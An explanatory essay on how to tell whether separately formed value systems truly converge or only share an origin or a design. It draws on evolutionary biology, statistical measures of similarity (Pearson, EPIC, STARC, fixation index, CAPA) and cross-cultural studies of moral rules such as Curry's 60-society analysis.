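# Whether independently formed value systems converge, and how to tell convergence from shared origin or shared design

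## What convergence of values means, and what else can explain agreement

Values converge when separate agents arrive at similar values from different starting points. The agents can be people, societies, animals or artificial systems, so the subject draws on anthropology, evolutionary biology, moral philosophy and computer science. In all of these fields, agreement is easy to observe but its cause usually isn't, because two agents that never had any contact can agree as closely as two that had the same teacher.

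Suppose two people each rank twenty possible outcomes, such as a year of good health, a lost friendship or a rise in pay, and their rankings are nearly identical. Each may have thought hard and reached the same conclusions independently, or they may be brothers who learned the same values growing up. The close match alone can't settle which explanation is right. For that we need either the two people's histories or details in the rankings that we would expect under one explanation but not the other.

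### What two agents can agree about

A *value system* is what an agent treats as better or worse across many outcomes, and how it weighs those values when they conflict. Two value systems can match at one level and differ at another.

If Anna and Maria both care about health, money and free time, they agree on which things matter. If both also put health above money and money above free time, they agree on the order. They can still disagree on the trade-off. If Anna would want $5,000 a year to accept a slightly higher risk of back injury and Maria would want $500, a job that carries the risk and pays $2,000 more a year will attract Maria but not Anna.

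Value systems can also agree at the level of action, but matching behaviour is rather weak evidence of matching values. Two shopkeepers may both give correct change, one because he thinks cheating is wrong and the other because he fears for his reputation, and nobody can tell them apart until they serve a customer who would never find out he had been cheated. People with the same values can also act differently, as when two parents want exactly the same thing for a sick child but disagree about which medicine works. A claim of convergence therefore needs to specify the level of agreement. Agreement that certain things matter is the easiest kind to find, since nearly everyone agrees that pain matters. A numerical measure of similarity can pick up agreement at one level and miss it at another.

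### Six explanations of agreement

The explanation that most weakens the case for convergence is a *measurement artefact*, similarity that the test itself produces. If a café asks its customers whether they prefer clean or dirty cups, almost all of them will say clean, but the café will learn nothing about how alike their tastes are.

Often the agreement is real but has a single source. Two sisters who live on different continents both refuse to throw away bread because their grandmother went hungry and raised the family not to waste food. This is *shared origin*, similarity inherited from a common source such as an ancestor, a parent culture or a body of text. *Transmission* is similarity that arises when one party copies or learns from the other after they have separated, as when a man starts composting because his neighbour does. *Shared design* is similarity that makers build in. Thermostats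 from two rival factories have no common ancestor and no contact with each other, but both hold a room at 20°C because their manufacturers had the same idea of comfort.

In the remaining cases, the parties reached their agreement separately. Fishing villages on opposite sides of an ocean may both expect a crew with a good catch to share it, because each boat's luck varies and sharing keeps everyone fed. This is *common pressure*, in which separate parties face the same problem and the same solution works. Two pupils in different schools may both work out that 17 times 23 is 391. This is *shared insight*, in which separate parties reason their way to the same correct answer. Whether moral questions have correct answers of this kind is an old dispute, and shared insight can explain moral agreement only if they do.

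People who find convergence interesting usually have common pressure and shared insight in mind. The two are hard to separate because correct answers tend to be advantageous. A trader who multiplies badly, for example, loses money. We can tell them apart only where separate parties accept the right answer even though it gives them no advantage or puts them at a disadvantage. Several explanations can also apply at once. The sisters might have inherited their rule about bread and then kept it because food was expensive in both of their new countries.

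### Why independence gives agreement its weight

How strongly agreement supports a conclusion depends on what caused the agreement. Suppose two doctors examine a mole, and each calls 80 percent of malignant moles malignant but also calls 20 percent of harmless ones malignant. Both say this mole is malignant. If their errors are independent, the probability that both would say this is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for a malignant mole and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for a harmless one. Their agreement is therefore 16 times as likely if the mole is malignant as if it is harmless.

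If the second doctor simply copied the first one's notes, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the agreement favours malignancy by 4 to 1, the same as the first doctor's verdict alone. Adding a hundred more doctors who copied the notes would not change that ratio. If the second doctor copies half the time and judges for herself the other half, the figures are 0.72 and 0.12, or 6 to 1, so even partial dependence weakens the evidence considerably. Counting related or neighbouring cases as independent evidence is a version of the same error, which anthropologists who compare societies call Galton's problem.

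The same arithmetic would apply to a moral claim that many traditions accept, if each tradition was more likely to accept the claim if it was true than if it was false. That condition is contested, and there is no equivalent of a biopsy to check it against. Independence is also not enough. If separate societies all condemn theft because societies that tolerate it fall apart, their agreement is good evidence that the rule works, but it is evidence that the rule is *right* only with a further argument connecting the two.

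Someone who wants to predict the values of an unfamiliar mind, such as a little-studied animal or a new artificial system, does not need that further argument. If common pressure explains the agreement, the prediction can extend to a new mind that faces the same problem. Shared origin supports predictions about other members of the same family (the next cousin will probably save bread too) but gives very little basis for predicting the values of anyone outside it. Agreement among a dozen language models that learned from overlapping text may therefore be little better as evidence than the values of one of them.

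### Camera eyes and degrees of independence

Biologists have long distinguished two kinds of similarity between species. *Homology* is similarity inherited from a common ancestor, and *analogy* is similarity that arose separately because the traits serve the same function.

The standard example of analogy is the camera eye, in which a lens focuses an image onto a light-sensitive sheet, the retina. Vertebrates have one, and so do octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system highlights* that the last common ancestor of the two groups had no image-forming eye. The two eyes are also built differently. In octopuses and their relatives, light falls directly on the light-sensing cells, while in vertebrates it first crosses several layers of other cells. The light-sensing cells themselves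 are also of different types. Vertebrates do much of the early processing of the image in the retina, while squid appear to do the equivalent work in the brain's optic lobes.

Shared genes complicate what has so far looked like a case of common pressure. Both groups inherited Pax6, a gene that controls other genes during development, and mutations in it damage the eyes of flies, mice and humans. When experimenters switched on the mouse version of Pax6 in the wrong part of a developing fly, extra fly-eye tissue grew there, which *Primer and interviews*, a review of how body forms evolve, describes as striking. Gavriouchkina and colleagues also cite a finding that more than 60 percent of the gene transcripts in the octopus eye have counterparts in vertebrate eyes.

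Some of that overlap presumably comes from genes that almost any cell needs. Yoshida and Ogura (2011), in *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye revealed*, used a stricter filter. They took genes active in the eyes of squid and octopuses and excluded those they also found in the eyes of scallops and of the nautilus, a relative of the octopus with a simple pinhole eye. Of the 5,707 genes that remained, 1,571 had matches among the genes active in vertebrate eyes. Yoshida and Ogura suggest that these old genes could have taken on their roles in the eye separately in the two lineages. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* uses the term "deep homologies" for such inherited parts, which are older than the organs that now use them.

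Shared use of Pax6 is still poor proof that all eyes descend from one ancestral eye. Navet, Buresi and colleagues (2017), in *The Pax gene family*, found Pax6 active in the cuttlefish's cornea and the tissue around its eye, but not in the retina at any stage of development they examined. When Mikula Mrstakova and Kozmik (2024), in *Genetic analysis of medaka fish illuminates conserved and divergent roles of Pax6*, disabled one version of the gene, the lens failed to form, but the retina's precursor cells kept most of their ability to develop.

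Expert opinion has changed accordingly. An influential 1977 survey concluded that light-sensing cells had evolved essentially from scratch 40 to 65 separate times. *The new biology*, a review of evolutionary theory, treats that figure as outdated, the product of an era that paid too little attention to ancestry. It argues that some parts of eyes are homologous and some aren't, and that the answer also depends on how far back one looks. So whether a trait arose independently depends on how it is described. Squid and humans evolved image-focusing lenses separately, but both inherited the use of Pax6 in building their eyes. Values can also be partly inherited and partly independent. Two peoples might have inherited a readiness to resent cheats from the same remote ancestors, yet written their fraud laws with no knowledge of each other.

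### Shared quirks point to a common source

When the history is missing, the best clue to a shared origin is usually a shared detail that serves no purpose. Scholars who reconstruct ancient texts from surviving handwritten copies worked this out in the nineteenth century, and their maxim is "community of error implies community of origin." Two copies with the same odd mistake probably descend from one earlier copy that contained it, whereas a shared correct word isn't evidence of how the copies are related, because any careful scribe would have preserved it.

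Darwin reasoned the same way about species, as *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* (Sober, 2010) illustrates with two examples. Humans and monkeys both have tailbones, and because tailbones are useless in humans, the resemblance is good evidence of common ancestry. Sharks and dolphins share a torpedo-shaped body, but that shape helps any large animal that hunts in water, so one might expect it whether or not the two were related.

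The reasoning behind this is the Law of Likelihood, which Sober (2024) uses in *Common Ancestry* to assess Darwin's rule. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. For example, suppose one village forbids taking fish from other people's traps and requires thieves to pay their fines in white hens. A second, distant village may or may not have the same rules. The probabilities in this example are invented.

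| What the second village turns out to have | Probability under shared origin | Probability under common pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban on taking fish | 0.9 | 0.9 | Favours neither |
| The fine in white hens | 0.5 | 0.01 | Favours shared origin 50 to 1 |
| No fine in white hens | 0.5 | 0.99 | Favours common pressure about 2 to 1 |

The ban is useful, so the second village would probably have it in either case. The custom about hens had only an even chance of surviving in both places if the villages share an origin, but without a shared origin the match would be a remarkable coincidence. A historian who began by thinking shared origin ten times less likely than common pressure should now think it five times more likely. A second quirk of the same strength would raise this factor of 50 to 2,500, but only if the quirks could have survived or died out separately. If both come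 from one legend about hens, they count as one. Sober stresses that if a match favours common ancestry, a mismatch has to count against it, as the last row of the table shows. Here a mismatch counts far more weakly than a match, because customs often die out.

How strongly a match points to a common source depends on how probable the match would be without one, and the uselessness of the shared feature is only a rough guide to that. The side of the road a country drives on is arbitrary, but there are only two options, so unrelated countries will match about half the time and a match can favour a common source by at most 2 to 1. A useful feature can be strong evidence if hundreds of other designs would have worked equally well. Sober describes a case in which a useful similarity is better evidence of ancestry than a neutral one. Some mistakes are also easy to make independently. Two scribes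 who have never seen each other's work can leave out the same lines, because a scribe's eye can jump from one phrase to a similar phrase further down.

The rule also has limits. A shared quirk counts against common pressure and shared insight, but it can't alone distinguish among shared origin, transmission and shared design. Textual scholars face this problem when a scribe has mixed readings from two manuscripts. Dates can help. If a quirk first appeared in one group after the two had separated, it must have reached the other by some later route. A lack of shared quirks doesn't prove independence either, because scribes corrected mistakes they noticed, and a society or a designer can likewise remove oddities while keeping everything else it inherited.

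A trait or rule may also be useful today for reasons that don't explain how it arose. The skulls of young mammals have flexible seams that help them pass through the birth canal, but Darwin noticed that young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have the seams too. As Sober reconstructs the argument, the seams were probably there before live birth was, and later became useful in mammal births. Two societies may likewise both benefit from a rule today but have inherited it from a time before either faced the problem it now solves.

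A good case for convergence therefore needs more than a shared rule that works. It helps most to have evidence that the common ancestor lacked the trait, and to find that incidental details differ where the function is the same. The camera eye meets both conditions. Its incidental differences include two retinas that do the same job with light-sensing cells facing opposite ways.

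## How similarity between value systems is measured

Most measures of similarity between value systems begin with a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes an agent prefers. A researcher can then compare two agents' numbers outcome by outcome and calculate a similarity score. But utilities carry less information than quantities such as weights or prices, so only some scores make sense.

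### Utilities have no natural zero or unit

Suppose Anna's utilities for a year of good health, a pay rise and an extra week of holiday are 10, 6 and 0. If she has to choose between the pay rise and a coin toss that gives her either the health or the holiday, she takes the pay rise, because the coin toss is worth only 5 on average. If we double all three utilities and add 30, they become 50, 42 and 30. The coin toss is now worth 40 and the pay rise 42, so she makes the same choice. None of her choices could show which set of numbers is the real one, just as no temperature reading could show whether Celsius or Fahrenheit is the real scale.

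Squaring the numbers gives 100, 36 and 0, which keeps the order, but the coin toss is now worth 50, so Anna should take it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result in the 1940s. If an agent's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, a utility function describes them, and the only changes we can make to that function are multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

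Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Utility Engineering* that an agent's preferences among outcomes, without its preferences among gambles, determine only the order of its utilities, not the spacing between them. For language models, they estimate the spacing from how often a model picks one outcome over another. An outcome that wins 95 percent of the time gets a utility further above its rival's than one that wins 55 percent of the time. The spacing therefore depends on the assumption that the noise in the model's answers follows a bell curve.

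Anna's and Maria's utilities can each be stretched or shifted separately, so Anna's 10 and Maria's 10 don't show that they care equally about anything. A good measure should therefore give the same score whatever scale each agent's utilities are on. Plain distance doesn't, because it changes whenever one list is rescaled. For example, the statistic that Cronbach and Gleser proposed in 1953 adds up the squared differences between two lists. It works for a questionnaire in which everyone uses the same seven-point scale, but not for utilities.

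### Pearson, rank and cosine

The usual remedy is the *Pearson correlation*. For two lists of utilities a and b, with means ā and b̄, it is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Pearson's r subtracts the mean from each list of ratings and divides by the spread, so shifting or rescaling a list doesn't affect the result. It runs from −1 for exactly opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones. Budescu, in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, credits Cattell with dividing a list of ratings into three components, roughly its overall level, spread and shape. Pearson's r compares only the shape.

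*Rank correlation* applies the same formula to the positions in each agent's ranking instead of the utilities. It is the right choice when only the order is known, but it can't detect disagreement about trade-offs. If Maria's utilities for the same three outcomes are 10, 1 and 0, her rank correlation with Anna is 1, while Pearson's r is 0.85. Maria would take the coin toss that Anna turns down, because its expected utility for her is 5 and the pay rise's is 1.

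*Cosine similarity* treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between the two arrows:

cosine = Σaᵢbᵢ / √[Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²]

Cosine similarity is Pearson's formula without subtracting the means, so the two measures give the same result when both lists are centred (have a mean of zero). Otherwise the results can be very different. The ratings (9, 10, 11) and (11, 10, 9) rank three outcomes in opposite orders, and their Pearson correlation is −1, but their cosine is 0.99 because all six numbers are large and positive. Mazeika and colleagues use cosine to compare models with each other and Pearson to check whether one model's utilities stay similar when the wording changes. The two kinds of figure are comparable only if the utilities are centred.

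### When everyone agrees with everyone

Even a correctly calculated correlation can mislead, because most people like and dislike many of the same things. The table gives invented ratings of five outcomes by two members of a large population, along with the population's average ratings.

| Outcome | Average | A | B | A minus average | B minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good health | 10 | 11 | 9 | +1 | −1 |
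| A close friendship | 8 | 7 | 9 | −1 | +1 |
| A small pay rise | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A dull weekend | 2 | 3 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| A broken arm | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

The Pearson correlation between A and B is about 0.89, which most people would read as very similar values, even though A and B depart from the average in opposite directions and their deviations correlate at −1. The high raw correlation comes entirely from the *normative profile*, the average pattern of answers in a population, which makes any two members look alike. A correlates with this profile at 0.98 and B at 0.97.

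The psychologist Lee Cronbach warned in the 1950s that someone can seem to understand a particular person merely by knowing what people in general are like. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, treats the overlap between similarity and normativeness (how typical a person is) as a possible confound but also as an opportunity, since normativeness may itself be worth knowing. Vader, in *Cultural Normativity Index*, measures it by how close a person's beliefs, values and norms are to the average in their society. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* repeats the usual advice to separate the normative part of a profile from the distinctive part.

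The average being subtracted has to come from a large group. With only two people, their deviations from their joint average are always equal and opposite, so they correlate at −1 whatever the two believe. Subtracting an average also requires everyone's ratings to be on the same scale. When they aren't, a *partial correlation* has a similar effect. It removes from each list the part that can be predicted from the average, and in this example it is also −1.

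*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared language models by how often they chose actions that expressed each of ten values. It subtracted 10 percentage points from every frequency because a random chooser would pick each value 10 percent of the time. Subtracting the same number from every value does not change Pearson's r, so this correction leaves the normative profile in place. Removing the profile requires subtracting a different number for each value, equal to how often agents in general choose it.

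Whether to remove the normative part depends on the claim. A shared preference for health over a broken arm is no evidence that A and B have a special affinity. But if the claim is that human beings in general have converged, that preference is part of what needs explaining, and removing it would discard the evidence.

### Noise hides agreement

Agents don't always give the same answer twice. The *reliability* of a set of ratings is, roughly, how strongly they would correlate with a second set from the same agent whose values hadn't changed. Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how unreliability lowers a correlation:

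observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first list × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation between two agents' values is 0.9 and both lists have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.45. If both reliabilities are 0.95, it is 0.855. This affects any claim that values are converging over time. If early language models answer erratically and later ones answer consistently, the correlation between models could rise from 0.45 to 0.855 without their underlying values becoming any more similar.

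Noise of this size is common. When Huang and colleagues repeated a few scenarios in a long questionnaire, with the four options in a new order, their human participants gave consistent answers only 69.4 percent of the time. That percentage isn't a reliability in Spearman's sense, and averages over many answers are much steadier than single answers. If one question has a reliability of 0.5, the average of ten comparable questions has a reliability of about 0.91. Noise is a bigger problem for the deviations in the last two columns of the table, because they are small differences between large numbers and the same amount of error makes up a larger share of them.

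A researcher who knows both agents' reliabilities can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. When reliabilities are low, the estimate is imprecise and can even exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the two agents' errors are unrelated. If both tend to pick whichever option comes first, their shared errors make them look more alike. This is one reason Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of outcomes to a model in both orders.

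### High correlation, different favourites

Correlation measures agreement across all the outcomes on a list, but an agent with the power to choose will pick from the top. Suppose A and B each assign utilities to 1,000 options, the utilities follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Each agent's favourite will be, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above that agent's mean utility. B will rate A's favourite about 2.9 standard deviations above B's own mean on average, which is 3.2 multiplied by the correlation.

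So B loses about 0.3 standard deviations by letting A choose. This loss is fairly mild and grows slowly with the number of options. With a million options, B's own favourite scores about 4.9 and A's scores about 4.4. A lower correlation increases the loss more. At 0.5, B gets only 1.6 out of a possible 3.2.

These reassuring numbers depend on utilities following a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. If the distribution has heavier tails, so that extremes are more common, a single option can dominate an agent's choices while barely affecting the correlation. Suppose A and B agree exactly on 999 options, whose utilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but A places the last option 10 standard deviations above the average and B places it 3 below. Their correlation is about 0.92, slightly higher than before, yet A will choose an option that B considers close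 to the worst.

Heavy tails can also make two agents choose alike. If both rate the same option 10 standard deviations above the rest, they will both choose it even if they disagree about nearly everything else. The effect of heavy tails depends on whether the extreme ratings come from the part of their values that the two agents share.

### Differences that never affect behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers in this field have looked for measures tied more closely to what an agent would do. Instead of a utility function, they use a *reward function*, which gives a number to each step the program might take. Two different reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour. For example, if a cleaning robot gains a few points whenever it enters the kitchen and loses them when it leaves, the points cancel and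 its best plan stays the same. The general form of such a bonus is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any number attached to a state, s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such bonuses. EPIC first converts each reward function into a standard form that removes them. It then computes the Pearson correlation, r, between the two converted functions over a chosen sample of steps and turns it into a distance, √((1 − r)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

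An example from the EPIC paper shows the method's advantage over watching behaviour. A user prefers place A to B and B to C, while a program has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both would choose A, so the program's behaviour looks perfect until A becomes unreachable and it goes to C, the user's least favourite. EPIC can detect the difference before that happens.

Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small EPIC distance limits *regret*, the loss, measured by one reward function, from following the best plan for the other. The limit is looser if the sample of steps under-represents the steps the two plans would take, and the proof gives no limit if the sample omits any of those steps. For example, if we treat each of the 1,000 options above as a step and sample them all equally, each agent's favourite is a thousandth of the sample but all of that agent's behaviour, so the formula for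 the limit includes a factor of 1,000.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that EPIC evaluates a learned reward function on steps unlike those in its training data, where the rewards it assigns may be inaccurate. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argued in *STARC* that EPIC's limit on regret is the wrong kind. They wanted a limit on the worst-case loss as a share of the range between the best and worst available plans, and proved that EPIC doesn't provide one.

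STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of measures of the distance between reward functions. The distance is zero exactly when two functions rank all possible plans in the same order, and a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, or regret. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small simulated worlds, one STARC measure had a correlation of 0.856 with actual regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, another distance measure.

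This accuracy comes from tying the measure to one environment. In a world where nothing an agent does affects its rewards, every plan is equally good, and all reward functions are at zero STARC distance. That result is right for an engineer worried about losses in that world, but less helpful for judging whether two agents' values have converged, since the agents might choose differently if their actions did affect their rewards. EPIC with a broad sample of steps probably comes closer to comparing the values themselves.

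### Comparing societies

A society has no single list of utilities, and comparing national averages hides how much people within each country disagree. Brazil scores 38 and Turkey 37 on a well-known scale of individualism, though beliefs and values vary more among Brazilians than among Turks. *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) therefore borrows the *fixation index*, which geneticists use to measure how far two populations have separated. The paper treats survey questions as places in the genome and answers as gene variants, and applies the index to World Values Survey responses from 170,247 people in 80 countries.

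For a single question, the index compares how often two randomly chosen people give different answers when both come from the same country (H_g) and when both come from the two countries pooled together (H_T):

index = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

Suppose 80 percent of people in one country answer yes to a question, and 40 percent in another country of the same size. Two random people from the first country give different answers 32 percent of the time, and two from the second 48 percent, for an average of 40 percent. Two random people from the combined population give different answers 48 percent of the time. The index is (0.48 − 0.40)/0.48, or about 0.17. It would be 0 if the two countries had the same mix of answers, and 1 if everyone in one said yes and everyone in the other said no. Averaging over many questions gives an overall cultural distance.

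*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* reports published distances of 0.10 to 0.20 between countries and up to 0.12 within a country. The index is the share of all variation that lies between groups, so even at 0.20, four-fifths of the variation is among people in the same country. Two societies can therefore be close on this measure even if neither has anything like a common value system.

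### Agreement beyond chance

When agents answer multiple-choice questions, the simplest score is the share of questions on which they pick the same option. The trouble is that two good students will agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

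CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is the rate at which two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. With four options per question and two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 0.3 percent, so chance agreement is about 81.3 percent. If the models agree on 90 percent of the questions, CAPA, the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that they reached, is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46.

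CAPA can't be applied directly to values because its baseline depends on knowing the correct answer. A study of values needs another way to estimate how often unrelated agents would agree. The obvious candidate is the normative profile, which records how often agents in general choose each option. The result will then depend on whether those agents are people or other language models.

### No score identifies its cause

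None of these measures can show why two agents agree, because researchers calculate them from the agents' answers or utilities, which contain no record of their origin. When Goel and colleagues looked for trends in similarity, they had to use outside knowledge and compare each model only with models from other developers, since one company's models may have learned from each other. Muthukrishna and colleagues list culture, genes and personal experience among the origins of the survey answers behind the cultural distances. In their example, Hong Kong's people are genetically about forty times closer to China's than to Britain's, but culturally similar to both. They use their knowledge of history to attribute the cultural similarity with Britain to a century of British rule. The cultural distance would have been just as small if Hong Kong had arrived at the same values independently.

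## Moral rules in human societies

Philosophers argued about whether human societies share any moral rules long before anyone tried to measure it. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every rule of virtue had been "slighted and condemned" by some society. David Hume wrote in 1751 that people had esteemed justice, courage and fidelity "in all nations and all ages." Researchers have since searched the anthropological record for the counterexamples Locke expected and found almost none. But societies that agree may have inherited or borrowed their rules, so agreement alone doesn't show that they developed them independently.

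### Seven problems and seven rules

The search was a test of *morality-as-cooperation*, a theory that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in human life. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) take seven solutions from evolutionary biology and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The theory predicts a moral rule for each solution. The last column of the table gives the number of societies, out of 60, in which they found people treating the behaviour as good.

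| Problem | Cooperative solution | Predicted rule | Societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives carry copies of the same genes | Help them when the benefit to the shared genes exceeds the cost | Help your family | 47 |
| People gain by acting together but must know what the others will do | Conventions, leaders, signs of membership | Be loyal to your group | 44 |
| Free riders take benefits without paying | Help those who help you, and punish cheats | Return favours | 43 |
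| Fights over food, land or mates hurt both sides | Show strength instead of fighting | Be brave | 32 |
| The same | The weaker side gives way | Respect superiors | 35 |
| Two sides want something they could split | Bargain, with equal shares for equal power | Divide disputed goods fairly | 9 |
| Two sides want something one of them already holds | Leave it with the holder | Respect property | 54 |

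The last row is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose two people want a fish worth 4 to either of them, and losing a fight over it is worth −10. If they fight and each wins half the time, each gets (4 − 10)/2 = −3 on average. If whoever caught the fish always keeps it, and each is the catcher half the time, each gets 2 on average. Neither gains by breaking this rule while the other follows it, since challenging a catcher who fights back is worth −3 on average and walking away is worth 0.

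The theory predicts that no society will treat any of the seven behaviours as morally bad, except when the behaviour gets in the way of a larger form of cooperation, as when bank robbers are loyal to each other.

### The records of 60 societies

Curry and colleagues tested this on the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, which are descriptions of societies by researchers who lived in them. They used a sample of 60 societies chosen at random within six regions of the world. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, some of it by a trained ethnographer who stayed more than a year and knew the language.

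They collected the paragraphs that the archive's indexers had filed under ethics or norms and added others by keyword search, for a total of 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the three authors read every paragraph and judged whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. They passed the 1,426 relevant paragraphs to a third reader who didn't know the hypothesis. Agreement between the two sets of judgements, corrected for chance, was moderate, at 0.58 where 1 is perfect. For fairness it was only 0.14, because the third reader had counted any kind of sharing, while the authors had counted only the division of something in dispute. The three readers then discussed the discrepancies until they agreed.

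This left 962 observations of a society approving or disapproving of one of the behaviours, and 961 were approving. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired people for stealing openly because it showed they weren't afraid of anyone. Curry and colleagues read this as respect for displays of strength outweighing respect for property. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk treated respect for property as good.

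The coverage is patchier than the figure of 961 out of 962 suggests. The average society had evidence for 4.4 of the seven rules, so 156 of the 420 combinations of society and rule are blank. Most blanks are probably gaps in the record, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also tended to have evidence for more of the rules. Every rule appeared in every region, except that one region had no data on fairness. No region differed significantly from the rest, but with only about ten societies per region, the test could have missed fairly large differences.

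Some of the unanimity may also be a measurement artefact. Under the instructions, a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Those phrases sound approving in English whatever the society thinks, and words like "theft" and "cowardice" imply disapproval. An ethnographer who writes that a people disapproves of theft has already decided which takings count as theft. Still, the Chuuk passage shows that the method could detect a counterexample, and a society that admired men for running away from battle would not have been hard to describe.

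### Counting words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to the archive's remaining 196 societies by having a computer count words. They first listed words and phrases for keeping or breaking each of the seven rules, with suggestions from five colleagues, which gave them 371 items for the virtues and 148 for the vices. They then expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of related English words. This added many irrelevant words (WordNet lists "member" as a term for the penis as well as for someone who belongs to a group), so two of them judged which words were relevant.

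With this dictionary they again found most of the seven rules in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people got their food. They also checked the machine's results for the original 60 societies against the hand coding and judged the check a success. This shows that word counts can stand in for human readers, but not that the ethnographers were right, because both methods relied on the same archive.

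A word count is also poorly suited to finding counterexamples, because a sentence that praises stealing and one that condemns it contain the same word. The second study therefore adds evidence about how widely people talk about these matters, but the evidence for the claim that no society condemns the seven behaviours still comes mostly from the 60 societies covered by human readers.

### Galton's problem

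In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of 350 cultures to the Royal Anthropological Institute in London. He had found that marriage and descent customs correlated with a society's complexity, and he concluded that societies generally move from tracing descent through mothers to tracing it through fathers. Francis Galton, in the audience, objected that cultures can also resemble each other because one borrowed from another or because both descend from the same earlier culture. Unless Tylor could rule out borrowing and shared origin, he couldn't know how many of his cases were independent.

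Statisticians can put a number on the loss. When n cases are independent, the variance of their average (a measure of its uncertainty) is the variance of a single case divided by n. If every pair of cases has a correlation of ρ, that variance grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and the cases are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 60 societies with a correlation of 0.1, this gives 60/6.9, or about 9 independent societies. Adding more societies barely helps. At the same correlation, 256 societies count as about 9.7 independent ones, and the total can never exceed 10, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ. If the correlation is only 0.02, 60 societies count as about 28 and 256 as about 42.

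The number of independent societies in a sample affects how strongly we can claim that a rule is universal. If 60 independent societies all accept a rule, we can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 5 percent of all societies reject it. If the sample has only nine independent societies and all of them accept the rule, the limit rises to about 28 percent, so a sizable minority could still reject it, which would be consistent with Locke's view that some societies reject even basic moral rules.

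The formula simplifies by assuming that all pairs of societies are equally correlated, while real societies come in clusters. It also applies only to estimating an average, such as the share of societies that accept a rule. Studies of how two traits go together need other corrections. Researchers estimate ρ by checking whether related societies are more alike than unrelated ones, but if every society accepts a rule, there is no variation to check. They therefore can't determine from the 961 approving observations how many independent cases those observations represent.

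### Spaced samples and family trees

One remedy is to choose societies that are far apart. For the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, the anthropologists George Murdock and Douglas White started from about 1,200 peoples, sorted them into roughly 200 groups of closely related cultures, and picked one well-documented culture from each of 186 groups. Even then, they found that neighbouring societies in the sample resembled each other, in patches of three to ten depending on the trait. By a crude rule of thumb, the sample is equivalent to between 58 and 107 independent cases.

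The sample of 60 societies had the same purpose, but Curry and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't completely solve the problem. For example, the 11 societies in their Circum-Mediterranean region include the Hausa, the Kurds, the Libyan Bedouin, the Somali and the Wolof, who live thousands of miles apart but have mostly been Muslim for centuries. When all of them condemn theft, part of the reason may be that they learned from the same religion. The 196 societies in the later study are less carefully spaced because they are all the remaining societies in the archive.

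The other remedy is to use the relationships between societies as evidence. Languages that descend from a common ancestor form a family tree, much as species do, and the tree gives a rough history of the peoples who speak them. Suppose 12 of 40 related societies have a certain taboo. If all 12 are on one branch, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor adopted the taboo once and the others inherited it. If the 12 are scattered across the tree, the taboo probably arose several times.

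In *Broad supernatural punishment but not moralizing high gods precede the evolution of political complexity*, Watts, Greenhill and colleagues (2015) used this method to test the popular idea that belief in moralising high gods helped societies to grow large. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan had suggested this, according to Scientific American's *Complex Societies Evolved without Belief in All-Powerful Deity*. Moralising high gods are powerful creator gods who watch for immoral behaviour and punish it, and belief in them is supposed to make people behave well towards strangers. Earlier studies had found that large, stratified societies were more likely to believe in such gods, but those studies treated each society as a separate case.

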